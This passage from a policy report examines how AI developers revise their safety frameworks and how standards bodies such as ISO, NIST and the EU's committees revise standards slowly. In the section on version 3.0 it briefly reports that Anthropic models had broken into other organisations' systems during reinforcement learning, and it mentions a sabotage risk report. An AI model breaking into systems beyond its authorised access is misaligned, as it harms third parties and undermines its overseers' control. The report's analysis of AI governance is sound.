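A developer can also weaken a commitment without weakening its tests. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming five placeholder tasks in its policy, which made the text less demanding but let evaluators use better tasks. Tests can also become easier while the framework stays the same. Zhu's figures describe promises, about 60% of which concern evaluations and their consequences, so outsiders need the model reports to find out what testers did. Changes to how developers would run their evaluations had a strict rate of 72%, so the announcements are an especially poor guide to the protocol.

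### What the law requires of a revision

The EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 already oblige developers to account for their revisions. As Zhu summarises them, the duties are:

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers that have signed the code | Large developers of frontier models |
| Regular review | Assess the framework at least every 12 months | Not part of Zhu's summary |
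| Explanation | A changelog with each update, stating how and why the framework changed | A justification for any material modification |
| Deadline | Send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Publish the modified framework and the justification within 30 days |

A developer can meet these duties without telling readers much. In February 2026 Microsoft cut its framework reviews from every six months to at least every twelve. The changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", names the subject and gives a reason, but readers can't tell from it whether reviews became more or less frequent. The EU's legal minimum is also every twelve months, which may have given Microsoft a reason to do less than it had promised voluntarily.

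The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions made before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67% for the five made afterwards. Eight revisions by different companies are too few to show the law's effect, but there is no sign that it made the accounts more complete. The law does not define "material modification".

Zhu proposes an additional duty to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. This would help auditors, because an auditor who checks a company only against its current framework will miss every earlier weakening. Readers would also need the old versions. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, with a changelog that covers four versions, but it has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can read the reported changes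 but cannot verify them. The AI Office receives every update from companies that have signed the code, so it could already calculate a silent revision rate for each of them.

Zhu raises the main objection, that developers could comply in form only by publishing a redline that marks every edit but flags none as important. Readers could manage with that for a revision like 3.1, where the redline marked 15 passages, six of them editorial, but not for a complete rewrite. Zhu still thinks a redline would satisfy the duty, but that is hard to reconcile with the requirement to state each change's direction. A redline with a short list would work better.

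Someone also has to decide whether each change strengthens or weakens the test. A developer would probably describe many of the 54 mixed changes as improvements, but under Zhu's rule they all count as weakenings. The list could instead show what became stricter and what became looser, and let readers judge the overall effect.

A more serious worry is that developers would respond by promising less. If every loosened commitment must be listed publicly, a cautious legal department may prefer commitments too vague to loosen. We can't estimate the size of this effect from Zhu's data. The duty still seems worth having, since the people who revise a framework already know most of what they changed. It would work best alongside a rule on what a framework must contain.

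### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language in February 2026. Critics knew about this change, the most important one, from the first day, so a complete list of changes would not have settled the argument about the new version.

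In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain how the revision changed the policy's structure. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but stronger ones for more capable models, such as security good enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy started from demanding safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new policy starts from a lower level, and Anthropic raises its safeguards if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

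The old policy's restrictions were always conditional. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this to cases where another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

One reason Anthropic gave for the change was that its own evaluations were uncertain. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies finished. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and concluded that its thresholds would not persuade governments or competitors to act, as it had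 once hoped they would. It also considered defining its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made the fullest case for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks a public target works well if it is ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks for weapons questions, which he doubts they would otherwise have done. But the policy also drew effort towards a few prominent security measures, mainly against theft of model weights, and he suspects that ordinary security work suffered. He argues that when employees consider a rule unreasonable, they try to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose.

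Karnofsky's most important argument for evaluators is that a threshold with very serious consequences for the company can threaten their independence and make test results less trustworthy. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its old policy would have required safeguards that he saw no way of building in time, so the company would have had to stop or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. On this view, a report that only describes the risk is easier to write honestly.

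Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, replied that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". He compared it to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger answered that he had been describing what the policy's conditions were, and had made no claim about whether Anthropic would later change them.

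The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that other people had acted on those assurances, and that some had stopped criticising the company or gone to work for it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, accepted part of this. He wrote that the early text and employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this reflected poor judgement.

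Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception for competitors, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They valued the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their main reservations were that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies might copy the looser commitments without the added reporting, and that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself. They suggested modest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of ability.

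### What divides the two sides

Habryka and Karnofsky agree that the old policy was unworkable, and Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. They disagree about whether the company should have faced any consequences for breaking it.

According to thezvi, public anger enforced Anthropic's promise. Nobody could sue the company for releasing a model too early, so the promise got its force from the expected damage to Anthropic's reputation. Karnofsky wants revisions to face scrutiny and some friction, but he wants each change judged on its merits, without a presumption against loosening. He fears that developers will otherwise keep bad rules because they are afraid to admit mistakes. Both concerns are reasonable, but they suit different kinds of rule. A presumption against loosening makes sense for a promise that others have relied on, such as one about when to pause, but very little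 sense for a list of test questions.

They also disagree about two matters of fact. Karnofsky expects public goals with no fixed penalty to motivate staff about as well as the old requirements did, though he calls this an open question. He also thinks that a company that paused alone today would look alarmist and help its competitors. Williams and Freund think a pause could have credibly signalled danger and might have prompted others to act. Chris Painter of METR, in remarks in TIME that thezvi quotes, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

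### Telling adaptation from weakening

A weaker text is compatible with either account of a developer's motives, so outsiders need other evidence:

| Evidence | Points to adaptation | Points to weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Staff proposed the change before any model came near the limit | The proposal followed a result that the old rule made costly |
| Replacement | Another test or safeguard covers the same danger | Only a statement of intent covers it |
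| Old rule, new model | Both versions lead to the same decision | Only the new version permits the release |
| Later conduct | The developer sometimes accepts a costly delay | Every revision makes the next release easier |

The timing of version 3.0 is ambiguous. Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025, and Thomas recalls that staff had wide access to early discussions in January of that year, long before the models of 2026. But version 3.0 removed the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it was struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. Williams and Freund point out that the single threshold that replaced it matched the old policy's higher one, AI R&D-5, and that Anthropic no longer promised the affirmative case that AI R&D-4 would have required. Anthropic had by then published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, so it had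 replaced at least part of what it removed.

The most direct check would be to apply the old rule to new models. For a year after a revision, a developer could state what the previous version would have required of each model it released, without having to follow those requirements. NAEP did something similar in 1988 with the two versions of its reading test. For AI R&D-4 the answer might often have been "uncertain", but outsiders would have learned from a series of such answers that the change mattered in practice.

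Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in 2026. In April, thezvi had said that an extended pause by Anthropic, at a significant sacrifice, would lead to a public admission of error. A partial pause of a few weeks, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, probably doesn't meet that standard. But it does show that a company can stop some dangerous work without the old promise to do so.

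Cybersecurity illustrates how little outsiders can learn from a policy's text alone. Anthropic had said it was actively assessing hacking ability. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 neither mentioned hacking nor explained the omission, and Zhu found that Anthropic had silently dropped its commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Less than two months after version 3.0, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The omission looks badly timed. Someone who read only the policy would have thought Anthropic had lost interest in the danger, but the company continued to run hacking evaluations.

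### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four tracked dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would deal with it outside the framework, through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

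This can be read as an adaptation. The same revision introduced OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger, and persuasion fits them poorly because its harm tends to be neither immediate nor impossible to remedy. A laboratory test of whether a model changes people's minds may also be a poor guide to the effect of a real campaign, which depends on how many people the messages reach, so investigators who look for actual campaigns could learn more.

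The change can equally be read as a weakening. Investigations begin after release, so the framework no longer had a persuasion threshold that could delay a model. OpenAI had also written the criteria it applied. The rest of the revision gives little reason for a charitable reading, since Zhu counted 30 commitments that OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated and two that it strengthened. OpenAI silently dropped its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", leaving only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Its changelog also omitted a new exemption, under which smaller or fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

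OpenAI explained why it removed persuasion, so requiring it to list changes would have added little here. But outsiders couldn't check whether the replacement worked. OpenAI could have kept running a persuasion test without a threshold and published the scores beside its reports on misuse. The case for removing the threshold would be fairly strong if models had become much more persuasive while investigators found few effective campaigns, but OpenAI would have had a reason to restore it if the scores and the campaigns had risen together.

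Manipulation has since returned to companies' documents, this time in their compliance frameworks. Anthropic added "nascent" risk tiers for harmful manipulation to its framework in March 2026, and OpenAI covers manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

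## Why do standards bodies revise so slowly?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies such as Britain's BSI, revises slowly because it needs broad agreement among countries, and among experts who often work for competing firms. It allows 12 weeks for a single vote on a draft. By comparison, Anthropic updated its safety policy four times between April and July 2026.

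Regulators and customers tend to rely on formal standards, so a test written into a standard could stay in use long after testers have found a better one.

### From proposal to review

National bodies that commit to working on a subject become participating members of the ISO committee for it. A project normally goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start |
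| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft |
| Committee | Participating members comment, and the experts revise the draft |
| Enquiry | All ISO members can vote and comment, for 12 weeks |
| Approval | Members vote on the final text, for eight weeks |
| Publication | ISO issues the standard |
| Review | At least every five years, members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it |

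According to ISO, a draft passes the enquiry stage if two-thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 24 participating members and 12 others vote. If 18 of the participating members vote yes and six vote no, the draft meets the first condition. But if four of the others also vote no, 10 of the 36 votes are against, which is more than a quarter, and the draft goes back to the committee.

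An older ISO planning sheet gives a project three years by default and two on an accelerated track. Voting takes up less than a year of that. Experts spend most of the time writing the text and dealing with comments. A revision gets few shortcuts. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* explains that a proposal to revise a standard has to pass an acceptance process, just as a proposal for a new one does.

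ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a software-testing standard that ISO publishes jointly with two engineering bodies, took much longer than three years. Work began in May 2007. ISO had no working group with much experience of software testing, so it set one up, and by 2011 the group had members from more than 20 countries. The group could build on older American and British standards, but it took 76 months to publish the first three parts, which appeared in September 2013.

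| Part | First edition | Revised edition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concepts and definitions | September 2013 | January 2022 | 8 years 4 months |
| 2. Test processes | September 2013 | October 2021 | 8 years 1 month |
| 3. Test documentation | September 2013 | October 2021 | 8 years 1 month |
| 4. Test techniques | December 2015 | October 2021 | 5 years 10 months |
| 5. Keyword-driven testing | November 2016 | December 2024 | 8 years 1 month |

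Four of the five parts went about eight years without a revision. A review after five years followed by a three-year project takes eight years even if nobody misses a deadline. Members can ask for an earlier revision, but somebody has to be willing to do the work.

### Consensus lets participants hold out

Committees usually try to settle disputes before they vote. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a list of terms for American delegates, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important interest. A determined minority can therefore prolong a discussion, even if it would lose the vote.

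Seeking consensus can leave gaps in a standard as well as delay it. The working group for 29119 could not agree on whether its test processes should include static testing (checking software without running it), so it left static testing out.

Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, estimated how long commercial disputes delay standards. The data came from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that writes many of the Internet's technical rules. Anyone can submit a draft to one of its working groups, and the group's chair decides when the draft has reached "rough consensus", meaning support from well over half of the active participants.

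A 2010 manuscript of Simcoe's paper covers 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003, when the Internet became a large business. The drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision. For each group, Simcoe calculated the percentage of organisations on its mailing list that had commercial addresses, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

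Groups with many suits might be slow for other reasons, for instance because they work on harder technology. Simcoe dealt with this by using a second kind of IETF document as a comparison. Informational and experimental documents go through the same publication process, often in the same groups, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so firms have little reason to fight over them. In simplified form, the model is:

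days = a·S + b·C + t·(S × C) + other factors

S is 1 for standards and 0 for other documents, and C is the commercial percentage. The coefficient b measures any delay that affects both kinds of document, and t measures the extra delay for standards. Simcoe estimated t at 7.8 days per percentage point. The commercial share rose by about 30 percentage points over the period, which implies 234 extra days, or about eight months, for a typical standard.

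The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when the analysis allowed for authors moving controversial drafts off the standards track. The added delay could therefore plausibly be anything from five months to a year. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took even longer relative to the comparison documents, by about five months in the main estimate. Simcoe attributes this to professors having little to trade, whereas a large firm can offer rivals a patent licence or its support on another standard.

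Simcoe's study covers new Internet protocols, and it would be risky to apply its number of days to ISO, where countries vote. Its data also can't show whether revisions are more contentious than new standards. They could be more contentious because some firms already sell products that comply with the old text, or less contentious if the main arguments are over.

### Both firms want to switch, and neither does

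A finished revision helps only if people use it. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one if firms are unsure what others want, a problem called excess inertia. This can't happen if all firms have the same preferences and know everything relevant about each other.

An invented example with two firms, A and B, shows how. Each earns more if its product works with the other's, so each cares about what the other does. These are their gains and losses compared with both keeping the old standard:

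| | B switches | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| A switches | A +4, B +4 | A −6, B −1 |
| A stays | A −1, B −6 | A 0, B 0 |

Both would gain 4 by switching together. But A doesn't know B's figures, and thinks there is only a 50% chance that B likes the new standard enough to follow. If A goes first, its expected gain is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, so it stays. It would need to be more than 60% confident that B would follow before going first. B has the same doubts about A and also stays. Waiting is more attractive than this calculation suggests, because if the other firm goes first, the one that waited can follow and gain 4 without risk.

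If A knew B's figures, it would switch at once, because B would follow and gain 4 rather than stay and lose 1.

A standards committee lets firms tell each other what they want, which should help when they all prefer a new standard but none wants to switch alone. It helps less when one firm prefers the old standard, because that firm has a reason to exaggerate its switching costs. This reluctance to switch, known as excess inertia, therefore probably explains slow adoption better than it explains slow drafting, although experts may also put little effort into a revision that they expect nobody to adopt.

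Economists disagree about how common such traps are. Spulber criticises arguments about technology lock-in for presuming that the market has already failed, and for counting one failure twice. Firms can sign contracts with each other or build products that support both standards. The model describes how an industry can get stuck, but somebody still has to show that a particular industry is stuck for this reason.

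### Laws, certificates and laboratories

Laws and contracts often cite a particular edition of a standard. This prevents a committee that firms may not belong to from changing their duties, but a new edition has no legal effect until somebody amends the citation. The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, refers to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790. ISO published a new edition in 2025, and a manufacturer who followed only that edition would not automatically meet FIPS 140-3.

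Certificates cause a similar delay. Auditors certify companies against a specific edition of the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001. When a new edition came out in October 2022, companies with certificates for the 2013 edition had three years to move to it. A shorter period would have been hard on small companies, and auditors needed time to retrain. When a test method changes, testing laboratories have to buy equipment and get the new method accredited, so a laboratory that has just paid for the old method has little reason to ask for a new one.

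### Few experts, and who pays them

Yates and Murphy trace voluntary standard-setting to the engineering societies of the late 19th century. Technical committees in private organisations still do most of the work. ISO doesn't pay the experts who draft its standards. Their employers usually do, and most of the experts have other work to do as well.

Firms with a commercial interest in a standard have disproportionate influence because they can afford to send people to every meeting, whereas a university or charity may struggle to send anyone. A firm that is happy with the old edition can slow a revision without arguing against it, by declining to lend its engineers.

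Expert time is likely to be especially scarce in AI evaluation, because the people who know how to build a good test of hacking ability are the same people developers and public institutes need for the next model.

### Twenty-five years of FIPS 140-2

Cryptographic modules are the pieces of software or hardware that encrypt data. American federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information have to use modules that an independent laboratory has tested and that a government programme has validated. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the requirements, and replacing one version of them took most of two decades:

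| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2001 | NIST issues FIPS 140-2 |
| 2005 | NIST starts work on a successor |
| July 2007 | First public draft of FIPS 140-3 |
| December 2009 | Second draft |
| August 2015 | NIST asks whether it should use the ISO standard instead |
| March 2019 | The US government approves FIPS 140-3, based on the ISO standard |
| September 2020 | Testing under FIPS 140-3 begins |
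| 21 September 2026 | Last day for the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates under NIST's schedule |

Almost 12 years passed between the first draft and the approval of FIPS 140-3. The transition schedule then allowed certificates based on the 2001 requirements to stay active for another seven and a half years, until those requirements were more than 25 years old. After that, agencies may keep the old modules in existing systems if they accept the risk, but they shouldn't choose them for new ones.

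The drafting and the transition were slow for different reasons. NIST abandoned its own text and adopted ISO's, so the years spent on the first two drafts were largely wasted. The transition was long because manufacturers had to have their products retested, and the validation programme's queue often lasted more than a year. A shorter deadline would have left agencies with few products to buy.

The system also discourages repairs. A certificate covers a specific version of a module, so when a manufacturer fixes a security flaw, the repaired version has no certificate until the laboratory and the programme have processed the change. Until then, an agency has to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate. NIST has a quicker route for security fixes, but even that takes longer than publishing a patch. Manufacturers have responded by keeping as little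 code as possible inside the certified part.

AI developers change their models more often than manufacturers change encryption hardware. If a law required a certificate for each version of a model, a developer who found a dangerous jailbreak might have to choose between leaving it unfixed and losing the certificate by fixing it.

### The password rule

NIST's 1985 password standard set a maximum password life of one year. In 2004, its electronic authentication guidelines, Special Publication 800-63, also gave credit for complexity. They estimated a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. They gave an eight-character password 18 bits if the user chose it freely, and six more if the system required capital letters and symbols, which implied 64 times as many guesses.

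The estimate assumed that people would follow the rule in unpredictable ways. Many instead capitalised the first letter and put "1!" at the end, and attackers learned to try that pattern early. Bill Burr, who wrote the 2004 advice, told The Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he regretted much of it. He had wanted to study real passwords but couldn't get them, and had relied partly on a paper from the 1980s.

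Regular password changes had the same weakness. In 2010, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could guess the next one in fewer than five attempts. Users had made small, predictable changes, which gave little protection against an attacker who had already stolen a password.

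NIST reversed its advice in June 2017, seven years after that study. It told organisations that they should not require particular mixtures of characters or periodic changes, and that they should instead force a change when there was evidence of a breach. Other organisations had built the old rule into their own checklists, and their owners took longer:

| Checklist | What its owner did | Time after June 2017 |
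|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recommended security settings for Windows | Dropped password expiry in May 2019 | 1 year 11 months |
| NIST's own catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53 | Dropped its specific rule on maximum password lifetimes in September 2020 | 3 years 3 months |
| The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS | Allowed an alternative to changes every 90 days in March 2022 | 4 years 9 months |
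| The previous version of PCI DSS | Withdrawn in March 2024 | 6 years 9 months |

NIST took more than three years to align one of its own documents with another. It did not make the new advice mandatory until 2025, when it replaced "should not" with "shall not".

Administrators probably delayed this change because they had to pass audits. An auditor checks a company against a particular checklist, and someone who followed NIST's better advice could fail the audit for doing so, whereas someone who kept an unnecessary rule was unlikely to lose their job over it. The effort of switching can't explain much of the delay, because an administrator can turn off password expiry in a few minutes.

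The same thing could easily happen with AI tests. If banks or hospitals start to require a minimum score on a safety benchmark, the requirement may stay in their purchasing rules for years after the benchmark's authors have withdrawn it. When authors announce that a test is out of date, somebody also needs to know who has copied it into their rules.

### Europe's late AI standards

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. It states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

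CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible, gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The European Commission can't write the text itself and call it a harmonised standard. Its officials attend meetings as counsellors and observers but don't take part in the drafting, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, then in June 2025 extended the deadline to August. The extension can't have helped much, because Euronews (2025) had reported in April that CEN-CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. By early 2026 they were aiming for the end of the year, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (2026).

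Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert who chairs an AI quality consortium, attributes the delay to complex work, scarce resources, the need for consensus and the novelty of some requirements. For some parts of the Act, JTC 21 had no international standard to start from. It is also one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees to date. In a later post, Smith describes heated debates among its hundreds of experts about how to work and who could take part.

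In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the usual final vote and publish drafts that passed the enquiry vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this an "exceptional and temporary measure". The two bodies also set up a smaller drafting group for the most delayed texts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the changes could undermine consensus.

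Participation remains contentious. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reported that an unnamed complainant had asked the Commission about transparency and the mix of experts in JTC 21. In late November 2026, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

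### The Omnibus and the state of the drafts

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to comply without the standards. Parliament and the member states agreed on 7 May to postpone them, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives the old and new dates:

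| Systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Late standards were one of the official reasons for deferring obligations under the EU AI Act, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) reports that lawmakers feared keeping the original date would significantly raise compliance costs.

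The delay will have some effects even after it ends. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities are treated differently. A recruitment tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but under the new one it could stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives developers a reason not to improve old systems.

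Lawmakers fixed the new dates instead of tying them to the publication of the standards. This seems wise, because a company that dislikes the duties can no longer postpone them automatically by slowing down the committee. But lawmakers have moved the dates once, and companies may hope they will move them again.

By December 2026, only one of the standards had completed the process. On 19 October, the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286:2026 in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers AI providers' quality management systems, and following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The other main drafts cover risk management, data and bias, record-keeping and human oversight, accuracy and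 robustness, and cybersecurity. On 21 October, European Parliament Research described all the remaining standards as still in development.

JTC 21's first standard took 41 months from the Commission's request, only five months longer than ISO's default schedule and far less than the 76 months for the first parts of 29119. JTC 21 looks slow mainly because the Commission had allowed 23 months for a whole set of standards on a new subject, which was probably never realistic.

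None of these standards covers the evaluations that developers run on their most capable general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for such models. It pointed developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took another 41 months, the first standard would arrive in June 2030.

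### What slowness is good for

Under a stable standard, a laboratory can invest in equipment and a manufacturer can spend a year getting a module validated, because both expect the requirements to last. If NIST had replaced FIPS 140-2 every two years, some manufacturers would have given up on the federal market, and agencies would have had fewer good products to choose from.

Broad consent also gives authority to a standard. Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard, and a regulator who cites one can more easily defend that choice if the affected industries, their customers and independent experts have all had a chance to object. A standard written quickly by a small group might be technically better but still have less effect.

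Delay can also improve the result. In Simcoe's model, committee members keep looking for a better proposal, and some waiting is worthwhile because the technology improves. Waiting becomes excessive only when members hold out for proposals that benefit themselves and they can't easily compensate each other. An earlier version of the study found that standards that took longer received more citations, but this may be because people argue more about important standards.

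Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, treat consensus standard-setting as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. If the side with the better proposal is willing to wait longer, the delay helps to select it. But they find that an immediate random choice is sometimes better, because the gain in quality isn't always worth the wait.

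The history of 29119 suggests that a long process doesn't guarantee consent. In 2014, a year after the first parts came out, software testers petitioned ISO to withdraw the standard. They complained that it demanded too much documentation and that professional testers had never reached a real consensus on it. National bodies had agreed to the text, but many of those who would have to use it felt that nobody had asked them. The head of the working group replied to the critics, and ISO kept the standard.

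These arguments best justify slow revision where a change would force many people to replace expensive equipment or retrain. They are a much weaker defence of the password rule, which was easy to drop but stayed in force after its author had disowned it.

Whether a standard for AI evaluations can be revised slowly depends on what it contains. Definitions and rules for recording results could reasonably last eight years. Most of 29119 is of this kind, since it describes how to plan and document tests but lets testers choose which tests to run. A standard that named a particular hacking test would need revising much sooner, since even AISI's Zero Energy did not outlast its first use.

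## What makes institutions revise sooner, and at what price?

Regulators, standards bodies and testers have tried at least six ways to revise sooner. They can require a review in the rule itself, move the test method into a text that is easier to change, issue lighter documents, leave the work to evaluators outside the standards bodies, set tests by government order, or announce new editions years ahead. Revising sooner usually means narrower agreement, less public scrutiny or less comparable results.

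### Reviews written into the rule

American presidents from Carter to Clinton told agencies to re-examine their old regulations, with little apparent effect. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for exceptions. They define "planned adaptation" as cases where officials commit in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and also make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

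They collected 32 initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation. More than half dropped out because nobody could confirm that the agency had carried out its plan, or because the plan affected only minor requirements. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency had done the reverse: it published studies of what its rules had achieved, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a change. Five programmes remained:

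| Programme | What starts a review | Record up to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution limits | A five-year deadline in law | Reviews of all six pollutants, but often late |
| Aviation safety | An accident | Authorities adopted over 80% of more than 10,000 recommendations, which cover all transport |
| Medicines | Reports of side effects after approval | Weak, since doctors had little reason to report |
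| Human nutrition guidelines | A cycle of about five years, later only when sponsors paid | Repeated updates, then irregular ones |
| Animal nutrition guidelines | Available funding | Three reviews for dogs since 1970 |

The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress ordered the reviews in 1977, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened some limits and relaxed others as a result. It also changed what it measured. Early rules on soot and dust covered all suspended particles. Studies then linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, so the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. An AI evaluator who replaces single harmful prompts with long conversations makes a similar change.

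Congress also paid for ten years of research timed to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues consider this the main advantage of planned adaptation, because researchers and their funders have little reason to study a question that officials treat as settled.

But the EPA missed its deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. A review date therefore seems to work better when an outsider can enforce it. A developer's promise to review its safety framework every year has no comparable enforcement unless a law requires the review.

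Reviews also cost money, and some agency officials called them an unaffordable luxury. The human nutrition programme lost its regular funding in 1995 and then had to find sponsors for each review. Frequent revision can also weaken a rule, because it is harder to make a company comply with a requirement the agency may soon relax. McCray and colleagues found that pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies, perhaps for these reasons.

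All five programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule. Congress made the NTSB, which investigates accidents, independent in 1975, after the cargo doors of some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused officials of resisting the board's recommendations. METR and AISI do some of this assessment for AI, but developers decide how much the two organisations can see.

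The survey is weaker evidence about how common or effective such programmes are. Its cases came from a lawyers' summary and from suggestions by people in the field, so five out of 32 is not an estimate for regulation in general. The survey also did not compare results with those of similar programmes that had no built-in review. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records that Oye and Petersen later sat on the scientific committee of a 2016 conference that applied the idea to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

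### Rules that expire

An expiry clause, often called a sunset clause, ends a rule on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. This gives officials a much stronger reason to act on time than a review date does, because the old rule stays in force if they miss a review.

The European Commission has used this method for the rule that exempts many supply and distribution agreements from competition law. The 2010 version was due to expire on 31 May 2022, and the Commission began reviewing it in October 2018. The replacement took effect on 1 June 2022 and expires in 2034.

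Renewal can also become routine. The British Parliament had to renew the power to impose control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, every year from 2006. It renewed the power each time until it replaced the orders in 2011. A rule can lapse because legislators can't agree, as the American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons did in 2004, after ten years. If a duty to test AI models had an expiry date, a developer that disliked the duty would only need to delay its replacement past that date.

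For evaluations, it makes more sense for the results to expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model is safe for internal use, assuming that it has no internet access. The conclusion would lapse as soon as the developer connected the model to the internet, even if the audit were only a week old.

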